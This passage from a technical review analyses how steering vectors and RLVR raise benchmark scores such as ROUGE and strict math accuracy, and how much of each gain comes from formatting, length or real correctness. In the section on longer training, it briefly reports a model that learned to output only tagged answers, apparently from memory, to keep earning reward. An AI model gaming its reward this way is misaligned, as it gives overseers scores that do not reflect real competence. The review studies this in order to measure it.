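Copying from the source can also raise ROUGE. *SummAE* (2019) observes that ROUGE favours systems that copy source sentences, because it gives too little credit for paraphrases and synonyms. *SMART* (2022) compared several automatic metrics and found that all of them tended to rank copying systems too high. A vector could therefore raise ROUGE by making a model reword less, or by shifting its vocabulary towards that of the reference writers.

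ROUGE scores also depend on the software that computes them. When *CiteBench* (2022) replaced one ROUGE package with another, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose by about 3 points. The paper attributes most of the difference to stemming, which strips word endings so that "approves" matches "approved". This difference doesn't matter if the same program scores the model with and without steering, but it rules out comparing a steered score with a baseline copied from another paper.

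### What steering does to summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They usually sampled 250 texts per setting and tried eleven steering strengths from −5 to 5. The steering vectors were meant to change topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability, not to improve the summary. Each vector was the difference in mean activations between contrasting texts.

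ROUGE did not improve either. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about level with the sentiment vector at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and fell steadily outside that range. With the toxicity vector, they dropped sharply at strengths above 1. Across the models, strengths beyond 2 in either direction did substantial damage, though less in larger models. The models first invented details that suited the vector, such as good news for a positive one, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it.

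The start of this decline probably didn't show up in ROUGE scores. Human evaluators checked 25 news summaries per setting for contradictions with the source. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they found 1 without steering, and 3 and 4 at sentiment strengths of −1.5 and 1.5, where ROUGE had hardly changed. Those counts are too small to mean much alone, but the corresponding counts in the 1-billion-parameter model were 4, 10 and 9. Readability steering added fewer contradictions, presumably because it is meant to change the words and not the events.

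Similarity to the reference can also fall while summaries stay accurate. Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade 250 summaries at each strength of what appears to be the readability vector. At a strength of 1, BERTScore fell from 0.60 to 0.54 while the grade for faithfulness to the source barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92, most likely because the summaries' style had moved away from the reference. At a strength of 2, faithfulness fell to 0.69 and fluency from 0.98 to 0.45. Style can also move towards the reference. Asking for simpler language in the prompt slightly raised the similarity scores, and a vector could raise them in the same way.

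The experiment capped outputs at 50 tokens for conversations, 150 for news and 300 for papers, but length could still vary below those limits. In one published example, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was supposed to write three sentences. Without steering, it stopped in the middle of its fifth sentence. With a steering vector and a prompt for simple language, it completed six short ones. Braun and colleagues don't report average lengths at each steering strength, so their ROUGE curves don't separate changes in length from changes in content.

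### Studies in which the score rose

Few steering studies report a rise in ROUGE, and their figures don't show whether the rise came from better content, a change in length, or the loss of a preamble.

The largest rise in ROUGE comes from models that take audio as input. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) built a captioning vector by taking activations under instructions to describe a sound and subtracting activations under other instructions. Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 34.1 on ROUGE-1 when prompted for a caption, 40.1 with the vector and no prompt, and 36.0 with both.

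Adding a prompt undid two-thirds of the gain, which would be odd if the vector mainly helped the model recognise sounds. A simpler explanation is that the prompts made the model write longer or more formal captions than the reference writers did. This is a guess, because Baroudi and colleagues report neither caption lengths nor a score with stock phrases removed. They suggest that Qwen2-Audio already tends to describe audio when it has no instruction, which would mean the vector brings out an existing tendency. On Phi-4-Multimodal, the vector without a prompt lowered ROUGE-1 from 31.8 to 23.7, and adding it to the prompt raised the score by only 0.8.

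Baroudi and colleagues' transcription results show how much stopping at the right point can matter. With the vector alone, the models often transcribed a recording correctly and then continued with invented speech. Adding the prompt helped prevent this. A random vector of the same size did not reproduce the improvement in transcription. The researchers didn't run that control for captions, and it wouldn't have ruled out the possibility that the steering vector specifically changes caption length.

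Other gains come from personalisation, in which a model imitates a particular user's writing. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) derives a steering vector by contrasting a user's texts with generic responses that lack the user's style. ROUGE-L rose from 0.1299 to 0.1361 for long passages on a topic, from 0.0398 to 0.0411 for headlines, and from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for abstracts. The goal here is to match the user's style, so a gain from style is a success, though it isn't evidence of better content. But if the generic responses are longer than the user's texts, the vector will also encode brevity.

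The headline scores are low enough that output length is a plausible explanation. A 100-word output that shares two words with a 10-word headline scores 0.036. An output of the right length with almost no matching words could score about the same, and the results table doesn't include the lengths needed to distinguish the two cases.

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) has the same goal and tests where to add the vector. On one task, ROUGE-L rose noticeably with moderate steering around layers 19 to 23, while on another, strong steering in early layers caused large drops. The study also uses GPT-5 as a judge, which can recognise a paraphrase, but *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) warns that language-model judges can favour longer texts too. The same caution applies to *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (Ryu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used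 activations from English summaries to improve summaries in other languages. It relied mainly on a language model's grades because ROUGE didn't support all 24 of its languages.

One experiment shows how far word overlap can exceed correctness, although it used short factual answers and a simpler overlap score than ROUGE. In *Fusion Steering*, Chang and Yasin (2025) took 260 questions that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had answered incorrectly. They combined steering with a form of activation patching, using activations from a prompt that contained the correct answer. For each question, they chose the strength that gave the best combination of fluency and overlap with the correct answer.

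The number of outputs with an overlap of at least 0.5 rose from 53 to 113, but a language-model grader judged only 34 fully correct. Before steering, a fifth of the outputs had passed the threshold despite being wrong. The 34 are real corrections, but they can't show that the model is competent, because the intervention itself contained the answer.

### Checking a rise in ROUGE

The easiest check is to remove fixed phrases, which can be done on stored outputs. An evaluator makes one list of the openings and sign-offs in both sets of outputs, deletes them from both, and scores the outputs again. The part of the gain that disappears is format gain, in the sense used for boxed answers. The list should include only phrases that contain no information about the source, because deleting anything else would change the content of the summaries.

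The next step is to compare outputs of similar length. At the least, a study can report average lengths, as *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* recommends. A better comparison uses the prompt or limits on generation to make the unsteered model's outputs as long as the steered model's. If the unsteered model then scores as well, the vector raised the score only by changing the length.

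When generating new outputs is impractical, Sun and colleagues divide a system's F1 by the F1 of randomly chosen sentences of the same average length. This can reverse a ranking. TextRank, a program that selects an article's most central sentences, scored 34.5 with a 50-word limit and 36.3 with a 70-word limit. After division, the scores were 1.33 and 1.26, so the shorter summaries beat random selection by a larger ratio.

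Guo and Vosoughi tested this correction on 14 metrics, and for 5 of them it reduced agreement with human ratings of coherence. They instead estimate what each summary would have scored at the reference's length, and got the best agreement by removing only a quarter of the estimated difference. Some benefit of length may be real, since people in a small study by Sun and colleagues rated longer summaries as more informative. Matching lengths shows how much of a gain comes from length, but not whether the extra words are useful.

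Truncation is a cruder way to control for length. *SummAE* kept only the first sentence of each output, up to 20 words, before scoring. Preambles have to be removed before truncating, because cutting the council output to five words leaves "Sure, here is a summary", which scores zero. Truncation also doesn't correct for outputs that are already too short. To check for copying, it is enough to count how many of the output's longer word sequences appear in the source, with and without the steering vector.

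None of this tests whether the summary is true, because ROUGE does not use the source. Ryu and colleagues used a program to extract factual items from the source, the reference and the summary. It counts items found only in the summary as hallucinated, and reference items missing from the summary as omitted. Such a program would catch an invented date but not "rejected" in place of "approved". It could also miss an error they found in a Hungarian summary, which described a Scottish Cup semi-final as the final. Finding such mistakes requires a reader with the article, who should not know which summaries the vector produced.

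## What happens when only formatting features are added to a model?

A small Qwen model correctly answered 7 to an arithmetic question about Billy's DVDs, but a strict grader marked it wrong because the 7 was not inside an answer tag. After RLVR, the model did essentially the same arithmetic, put the 7 in a tag and got the point. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* and then test inside the model whether better formatting can raise the score. They identified the features that RLVR had strengthened, found that most concerned layout, and added them to the pre-RLVR model.

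Du and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. They trained it on mathematics problems, mainly with GRPO, an RLVR algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model received a reward only when it put the correct number inside an answer tag or a \boxed{} command.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

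Du and colleagues saved the model every 50 training steps from step 0 to step 600, which gave them 13 versions. A separate SAE for each version would not have let them follow a feature through training, because each SAE's feature numbers are arbitrary, and feature 4974 in one would be unrelated to feature 4974 in the next.

A common workaround is to start each version's SAE from the previous one so that features keep their numbers. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a set of files released with an anonymous paper, tests this by retraining an SAE on activations from a model that has not changed. The features still drift, and in one configuration, retraining seems to account for more than 90% of the drift that researchers would otherwise attribute to changes in the model.

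Du and colleagues avoided the problem by pooling activations from all the versions, training one SAE per layer on the pool, and then freezing it. The SAE for layer 27 has 12,288 features and keeps only the 32 most active at any one time. They passed every version's activations through it and calculated, for each feature,

drift = mean activation after training − mean activation before training

A positive drift means RLVR amplified the feature. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

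The largest drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. Only about ten features changed much at layer 27. The exact sizes are uncertain because another table in the paper lists drifts of 0.11 to 0.81 for individual amplified features, with no explanation for the difference. The SAE also leaves about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it would miss any change that RLVR made in that part.

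### Which features grew

To interpret a feature, Du and colleagues checked which tokens in the model's answers activated it most strongly. The most amplified features include one that responds to arithmetic operators and others that respond to the edges of math blocks in LaTeX (the typesetting language that includes \boxed{}), paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. RLVR suppressed features for the things and units in the problem and for the prose that connects the steps.

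Choosing features by their correlation with the reward during training gave a similar list. A feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93. About 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 steps.

"Formatting" describes these features only loosely. Paragraph breaks are layout, but a model that writes more operators is probably showing more of its working, which can help it reach the right answer. A vector made from these features could therefore raise the score partly through elicitation as well as through formatting.

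The amplified features also vary more between training runs than the suppressed ones. Du and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, by dividing the number of features on both algorithms' lists by the number on either list. This overlap was 0.61 for the most suppressed features and 0.28 for the most amplified ones. The kinds of token that the amplified features respond to are more stable. In Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the most amplified features again responded to paragraph breaks and markup, and in the larger model they also responded to operators.

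Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found a similar concentration near the answer in a different model, OLMo-2-1B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations to tell early RLVR checkpoints from late ones. A probe ranked a late checkpoint above an early one 93% of the time at the final answer token, but did little better than chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. Probes that detected inserted arithmetic errors worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints.

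This supports Du and colleagues' account, but the training had a small effect, raising accuracy on GSM8K only from 58.0% to 61.3%. The first checkpoint also came from step 200, by which time most of the Qwen model's formatting changes had already occurred.

The features that RLVR strengthens can depend on the training problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also applied one frozen SAE throughout training, but to layer 16 and with separate runs on easy, medium and hard problems. Medium problems strengthened features for drawing conclusions and checking proofs. Hard problems often strengthened features for surface patterns, such as LaTeX subscripts and the letters that label points in geometry, and weakened features associated with reasoning. The study ranked features by how strongly they responded to a chosen list of reasoning words, so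 it was more likely to find reasoning features than Du and colleagues' study was. Even so, its results make it unsafe to assume that RLVR amplifies only layout features.

### Adding the amplified features

Du and colleagues added the directions of the amplified features to the starting model's residual stream at layer 27:

h′ = h + α(d₁ + d₂ + …)

Each d is the direction of one amplified feature. At most one layer remains after the vector is added, so the vector mainly changes which token the model writes next. Almost the only way it can affect the arithmetic is by changing the text the model then reads.

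They scored every output with two graders, a strict one that applies the same rule as the reward and a lenient one. The lenient grader takes the number in a box. If there isn't one, it takes the number in an answer tag, and if that is missing too, it takes the last number in the output. The wrapper rate is the share of outputs that contain a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is right.

At α = 10, the best of the four strengths, strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.192 and the wrapper rate from 0.092 to 0.600. Lenient accuracy rose only from 0.275 to 0.333. The paper doesn't name the benchmark or give the number of questions for this test, but its confidence intervals fit 120 questions, and every reported proportion then corresponds to a whole number of outputs:

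| Condition | Right, any format | Wrapped, right or wrong | Right and wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| α = 5 | 30 | 38 | 9 |
| α = 10 | 40 | 72 | 23 |
| α = 15 | 24 | 56 | 14 |
| α = 20 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| After RLVR, no steering | 37 | 64 | 21 |

Steering at α = 10 did about as well as RLVR on all three measures. At α = 15 the benefit shrank, and at α = 20 the model broke down, with one right answer in 120. Du and colleagues attribute this to activations far outside the model's normal range.

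The unsteered model had already stated 33 right answers, so a vector that only put wrappers around them could have raised strict accuracy to as much as 33 out of 120. Strict accuracy reached 23, so better formatting alone is enough to explain the whole rise. But the larger lenient score suggests that something else might have changed too.

#### Splitting the gain

To separate the two influences, Du and colleagues use an approximation:

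strict accuracy ≈ lenient accuracy × wrapper rate

The product of the two rates would be an exact estimate if the model wrapped right and wrong answers equally often. It rises by about 0.175, from 0.275 × 0.092 = 0.025 before steering to 0.333 × 0.600 = 0.200 at α = 10.

How much of this change is due to each factor depends on which one changes first. If the wrapper rate changes first, it contributes 0.275 × 0.508 = 0.140, and the change in correctness contributes 0.600 × 0.058 = 0.035. If correctness changes first, it contributes 0.005 and the wrapper rate contributes 0.169. Averaging the two orders gives about 0.154 for wrapper use and 0.020 for correctness, so wrapper use accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the change in the product.

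Strict accuracy actually rose by 0.142, which is 0.033 less than the rise in the product. Most of that difference comes from the unsteered model, which wrapped only 11 answers but got 6 of them right, a much higher rate than its 33 out of 120 overall. The product therefore underestimates the unsteered model's strict accuracy by 0.025. At α = 10, it overestimates strict accuracy by 0.008. Both errors are hard to interpret because the unsteered model wrapped so few answers.

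Lyu's subtraction, which gave the format shares for released models, attributes 59% of the gain to formatting, less than the product does. Right answers rise by 17 under the strict measure and by 7 under the lenient one, so the other 10 are format gain. The share is lower because the subtraction counts each additional right answer in full, while the product counts it only in proportion to its chance of having a wrapper.

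Both calculations depend on those 7 extra right answers, which could easily be noise. If the steered and unsteered outputs were independent samples, a 95% interval for the change in lenient accuracy would run from about −6 to +17 percentage points. Pairing the outputs question by question would probably narrow this interval, but the paper reports only totals. Choosing the best of four steering strengths on the same questions also makes the result look slightly better than it is.

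Format also affects the lenient grader's score somewhat. When an output has no wrapper, the grader takes the last number, which may be a quantity other than the answer. A vector that adds wrappers makes the grader more likely to take the intended number, so even some of the 7 could come from formatting.

#### How specific is the effect?

As a control, Du and colleagues steered with random directions. They report only that these did not produce the same peak, without giving scores or the number of directions they tried. If the random vectors were as large as the real one, this is some evidence that the effect depends on the chosen features and not just on disturbing the model. The control can't show whether those features affect layout or reasoning, because a random vector would probably affect neither.

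The text itself gives more direct evidence. Steering increased the proportion of operators and reduced the proportion of content words, as RLVR had done.

In an earlier analysis of the same kind, Du and colleagues used only lenient grading and much stronger doses, and concluded that steering was useless or harmful. They keep that analysis in an appendix and call it misleading, because a lenient grader ignores the improvement in format and large doses damage the output. Their criticism of the doses is fair. But lenient grading is the appropriate way to test whether steering produces more right answers, and the newer results still show no clear gain by that measure.

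According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers "around 80%" of the gain from RLVR. In the table, however, steering added 17 answers that were both right and wrapped, compared with 15 from RLVR, so it recovered 113% of the strict gain. It recovered 115% of the gain in wrappers. It is unclear what the 80% refers to, and no other result in the paper yields it. A ratio between gains as small as 15 and 17 answers is also very imprecise.

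#### Does the trained model rely on these features?

A vector can make a model write wrappers even if the trained model writes them for another reason. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show the same problem with a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Other researchers had made the model decline to answer questions by steering strongly with this feature. When Che and Li set it to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its normal activations, the share of questions the model declined rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. Setting it to the much higher value that the earlier steering produced raised the share by 12 points.

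It's hard to tell whether α = 10 is a natural steering strength for the Qwen model, because Du and colleagues don't report the scale factor s by which they divided activations to train their SAE. Their steering formula adds the directions without multiplying by s, so an α of 10 raises each feature by 10/s in the SAE's units.

The missing test is to remove the amplified features from the trained model and see whether it stops writing wrappers. Du and colleagues removed features from that model, but they chose different features and measured something else.

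### Removing arithmetic features and adding them back

They assembled a second set of features, R, to represent arithmetic. Each feature in R had to be strongly active in the starting model's rare correct answers, distinguish hard mathematics prompts from trivial ones, be amplified by RLVR on several mathematics benchmarks, and be prominent late in the solution. For comparison, they chose a set of seven formatting features, F, and random sets of the same size as R.

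The researchers removed a feature by subtracting its contribution from the residual stream at each token where it was active. Removing R from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. Removing F changed accuracy by at most 0.008, and removing random sets of features had almost no effect.

Without R, the model still wrote what looked like structured reasoning, but it got the numbers and intermediate results wrong. Scores on MMLU, school science questions and logical deduction hardly changed. So R seems to matter specifically for arithmetic, not for the model's general ability to write answers.

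The size of the effect is less certain. These proportions also fit a sample of 120 questions, which would mean that right answers on GSM8K fell from 43 to 29. In the same table, removing R lowers the GSM8K score by 0.300, or by 0.34 to 0.37 across four training algorithms. The paper doesn't explain why these drops are so much larger. The score falls in every case, though, so the effect is probably real.

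The comparison with F is weaker than it looks. F contains none of the amplified features that Du and colleagues name, so the comparison doesn't show what removing the features behind the steering result would do to the trained model. Removing a perfect set of wrapper features should lower strict accuracy without changing lenient accuracy, but Du and colleagues don't report strict accuracy for this test.

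R could also have a more limited role than its name suggests. If earlier layers complete a calculation, features at layer 27 may only carry the result to the output, and removing them would corrupt the numbers as much as disrupting the calculation itself.

Adding R to the starting model worked much less well than adding the amplified features. Adding R's directions did not reproduce the effect of RLVR. Holding R's features at a fixed activation level worked better, but the best level raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from RLVR. The 0.34 must come from a different comparison than the steering test, where RLVR raised strict accuracy by 0.125 and lenient accuracy by 0.033, but Du and colleagues don't identify that comparison.

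They observe that R stays active while the trained model writes a solution but fades in the starting model, and conclude that R reflects a computation the model has to sustain. But sustained activity can't be all that is missing, because holding the activation constant presumably keeps R active throughout. A plausible explanation is that the features have to take different values at different tokens, depending on the numbers in the problem, which a constant can't do.

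A difference between adding and removing is not peculiar to arithmetic. Che and Li tested directions that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, using values that the models produce naturally. They measured what fraction of the normal difference in declining to answer each operation could transfer or eliminate:

| Model | Adding the value for unfamiliar names | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
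| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |

If a behaviour needs several components at once, removing one can destroy it, but adding one is not enough to produce it. Adding one is enough when each component can produce the behaviour by itself, but removing one then does little because the others remain. R resembles the Gemma case. The format features might fit either pattern, because Du and colleagues added one set of features and removed a different set.

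Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, report a more positive result from adding features. They trained a crosscoder, a type of SAE that represents several models with one shared set of features, on a base model and versions of it trained with reinforcement learning or on written solutions. They selected features that were more active in the reinforcement-learned model on questions that it got right and the base model got wrong, and that appeared across all their tasks. Suppressing these features made the reinforcement-learned model worse, and amplifying them improved the base model, including on tasks that had not been used to find the features.

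Shi and colleagues interpret the features as controlling generalisation, but their selection method could also pick out formatting features. As in Lyu's comparisons, some of the base model's failures may be right answers that the scoring program couldn't parse, and very different tasks share the need for a readable answer. One of their base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as guessing on its five-option questions, while the trained version scored 50.5%. A model of that size probably knows more everyday facts than a score of 20.1% implies, so scoring answers leniently before and after amplification would help show how much of any gain comes from formatting.

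### Longer training and more right answers

Formatting was not the only thing that changed when Du and colleagues trained for longer. The original run seemed to level off, but they traced this to a schedule that gradually reduced the size of the training updates. They restarted from the plateau and continued for 2,000 steps with updates of constant size:

| Condition | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Wrapper rate |
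|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.108 |
| After the longer run | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.983 |

Adding wrappers alone could have raised strict accuracy to 0.300 at most, because the starting model stated the right answer to only that share of questions. The trained model scored higher than that, so it must have given more right answers by the lenient measure. Its strict and lenient accuracies are equal, so it also wrapped every right answer. By Lyu's subtraction, format gain accounts for 0.250 of the 0.358 rise in strict accuracy, or about 70%.

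If this test also had 120 questions, the number of right answers under lenient scoring rose from 36 to 49. Treating the two sets of outputs as independent gives an interval for the increase of about −1 to +23 percentage points. A real improvement is likely, but one run with this many questions doesn't establish its size.

Some of the improvement could come from fewer answers being disrupted by garbled or irrelevant output, rather than from better arithmetic. In the related model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the features that RLVR suppressed most were active on malformed characters, stray Chinese text, fragments of code and long runs of blank lines. A model that stops producing such output will finish more of the solutions it was already capable of.

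A model can earn high reward without writing out its solutions. In one heavily trained run, the average output on the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model had learned to write only an answer in a tag. It kept earning high rewards, most likely because it had memorised the answers. On new problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length.

Du and colleagues then asked whether the newly solved problems had really been beyond the model. Using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B instead of the model they had steered, they found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose the likeliest next token and got right after RLVR. They sampled 64 answers to each problem from the untrained version:

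| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 solved | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The untrained model solved every problem at least once and was right in almost a quarter of its attempts on average, so by the pass@k test these are elicitation gains. This is less certain for the hardest few problems, because the figure of 0.97 at 32 samples implies that some had only a few correct answers out of 64. Du and colleagues don't report checking the reasoning behind those answers, whereas Yue and colleagues did so for their hardest questions.

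Bangera and Gupta found much the same with OLMo-2-1B on a broader set of problems. With 256 attempts, its earliest RLVR checkpoint already solved 94.5% of 128 GSM8K problems, and the final one solved 96.9%, or three more problems. Neither experiment provides much evidence about difficult mathematics, because small models can solve most of GSM8K given enough attempts.

Worked examples in the prompt are a cheaper test of elicitation, and here the benchmarks disagree. Du and colleagues measured accuracy with and without examples, before and after RLVR, in a model that they don't name:

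| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR, no examples | 0.396 | 0.360 |
| Before RLVR, with examples | 0.748 | 0.452 |
| After RLVR, no examples | 0.760 | 0.614 |
| After RLVR, with examples | 0.732 | 0.450 |

On GSM8K, just adding examples to the prompt closed 97% of the gap between the untrained model and the one trained with RLVR. On MATH-500, it closed only 36%, which might suggest that RLVR taught the model something new about harder problems.

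The last row makes that conclusion doubtful. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.614 to 0.450, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.452 with the same prompt. The examples may have lowered the untrained model's accuracy too, in which case 0.452 underestimates what it could do with a more suitable prompt. A better test would be to sample the untrained model many times on the MATH-500 problems that only the trained model solves, but Du and colleagues ran this test only on GSM8K.

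## Why do vectors built to raise accuracy work?

Du and colleagues built their vector from features that RLVR had already amplified. RLVR can also train a vector directly while the model's weights stay frozen. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained vectors this way for seven open models and mostly matched the performance of ordinary RLVR, which adjusts every weight.

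### Training only the vectors

Each model got one vector per layer. During training, the model sampled several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program gave a reward of 1 to each solution with the right answer in a box and 0 to the others. As in GRPO, training reinforced the solutions that scored above the average for their problem, but it adjusted only the vectors. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the vectors contain about 245,000 numbers in total.

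Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, which include MATH-500 and problems from the AMC and AIME competitions, came out as follows:

| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
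| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

Only on the plain Llama model did the vectors fall clearly short, recovering about 70% of the gain from full training.

Sinii and colleagues offer this as further evidence that reasoning training amplifies behaviour the base model already has. The inference is reasonable, because a steering vector adds the same numbers at every token of every problem. It can't contain the solution to any of them, so all the calculation specific to a problem has to come from the frozen weights. But a vector might still combine abilities that the model never combines otherwise, as Turner and colleagues imagined, and only many samples from the untrained models could rule that out. Sinii and colleagues draw 32 samples per problem on the smaller benchmarks, but they report average accuracy, not the chance that at least one sample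 is right.

Format gain is also possible, because the reward depends on the answer being boxed. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.9% to 57.5% on MATH-500. A model that solves more than half the problems with a constant vector could probably solve more than 1% without it, so many of its earlier failures may have been unreadable or off-task outputs. The results don't include extraction rates or output lengths, which would help show whether this happened. Format gain is probably smaller for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, since Lyu found that similar base models already boxed nearly all of their readable math answers.

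### What the last layer does

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines how the vectors work. Vectors trained together can depend on each other, so the team trained a vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested each vector with sampling, which picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, and with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

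| Condition | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Vector at last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Vector at second-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| All weights trained | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

Switching to greedy decoding raises the untrained models' scores by about 10 points. That is over a third of what full training adds to Qwen's sampled score, and two-thirds of what it adds to Llama's. So these vectors work partly by stopping the model from sampling unlikely tokens, which a user could also do by changing the decoding setting. The earlier study avoided overstating its vectors' benefit in this way by comparing trained models that used sampling with untrained models that used greedy decoding.

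In Qwen, adding a vector at the last layer alone closes just over half of the gap to full training when both are sampled. No layers come after it, so the vector can affect the output only through the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. Adding the vector raises the scores of tokens whose rows in that matrix point in a similar direction. The row for the word "To" matched best, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (identical directions would give 1).

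The vector acts at every position, but raising a token's score matters only where that token was already a plausible choice. Sinii and colleagues therefore compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems. The largest increase was again for "To", mostly at the first token of the response.

They then removed the vector, typed "To" after each prompt, and let the untrained model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both decoding methods, which is about 75% of the gain the last-layer vector gave.

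This is probably the clearest case of elicitation among the steering results. The word "To" contains no mathematics, and it comes at the start of the response, while the extractor looks for the answer at the end. A response that opens with "To" is likely to continue with something like "To find the distance between the points, we", which leads into a worked solution. The prompt had already told Qwen to reason step by step and box its answer, so the word seems to start a procedure that the instruction didn't reliably start.

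An opening word could still affect formatting indirectly, because a model that starts a solution properly may also be more likely to finish it and box the answer. Comparing the extraction rate with and without "To" would show how often this happens. The test needs no access to the model's internals and is worth running before crediting all 10 points to better answers.

The effect is similar but much weaker in Llama, where the last-layer vector closes only about a fifth of the gap when sampling and adds almost nothing with greedy decoding. The vector mainly promotes "Step" as the first token, and typing "Step" after the prompt also improves the untrained model. With greedy decoding, typing the word works better than adding the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbs every later token.

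The tokens closest to Llama's vector also include "format" and several forms of "final". All the matches are weak, with cosine similarities of at most 0.12, and the measured changes in probability are mostly for "Step". Still, this vector could be partly a formatting direction, and measuring how much formatting contributes would require a lenient score.

### One layer earlier

A vector added at the second-to-last layer gives a larger gain than one added at the last, and its effect can be traced because it passes through only one more layer. In that layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points within the layer to see where it mattered.

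Adding it after the whole layer reduced Qwen's gain to about what the last-layer vector achieves. Adding it after attention but before the MLP preserved more than half of the gain, so the MLP does much of the work. Nearly all of the rest came through one attention head, and only through its values, the vectors that the head collects from other positions. A head's output is a weighted average of these values:

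output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where the weights w add up to 1

Adding the same vector c to every value therefore just adds c to the output, whichever positions the head attends to. The steering vector barely changes Qwen's attention pattern. As a check, the researchers trained a new vector to be added directly after attention, and it did as well as the original.

In their examples, the vector again promotes "To" at the start. Later it replaces "solution" with "calculations", which may discourage the model from ending too early. It also favours line breaks and the symbols that begin Python comments. These structural tokens are like those that Du and colleagues' amplified features respond to, but here they come before further working rather than around an answer.

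How the vector raises accuracy is less clear in Llama. About 70% of the gain remains when the vector bypasses attention, and no single attention head accounts for the rest.

The first-token explanation doesn't extend to the middle layers, where single vectors give the largest gains in Qwen, up to about 40% accuracy when sampled. Vectors from all the earlier layers cause similar shifts by the end of the model. These shifts have cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to each other, but only around 0.21 to the shift from the last-layer vector. As the effect of an earlier vector travels through the model, it becomes nearly perpendicular to the vectors that training finds at later layers, so the earlier vectors aren't simply early copies of the later ones. What the middle-layer vectors do is still unexplained.

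### Moving the vectors to a related model

If the vectors bring out something that related models share, vectors trained in one should help another. Sinii and colleagues moved the full sets of vectors, one per layer, between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model. They expressed the result as a share of the receiving model's gain from its own vectors.

The share of a model's own gain that it gets from another model's vectors varies widely. Vectors from the base Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the base Qwen2.5-7B 74%, but the share was only 32% when the vectors went from the base model to the mathematics model. Vectors from the mathematics version made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct slightly worse, though shares for that model mean little because it gains only 3 points from its own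 vectors.

The raw Llama scores suggest another explanation for successful transfer. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two prompts, one asking for the answer inside answer tags and the other asking for it in a box. The base model's vectors had been trained with the tag prompt.

| Prompt asks for | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Its own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 |
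| Box | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 |

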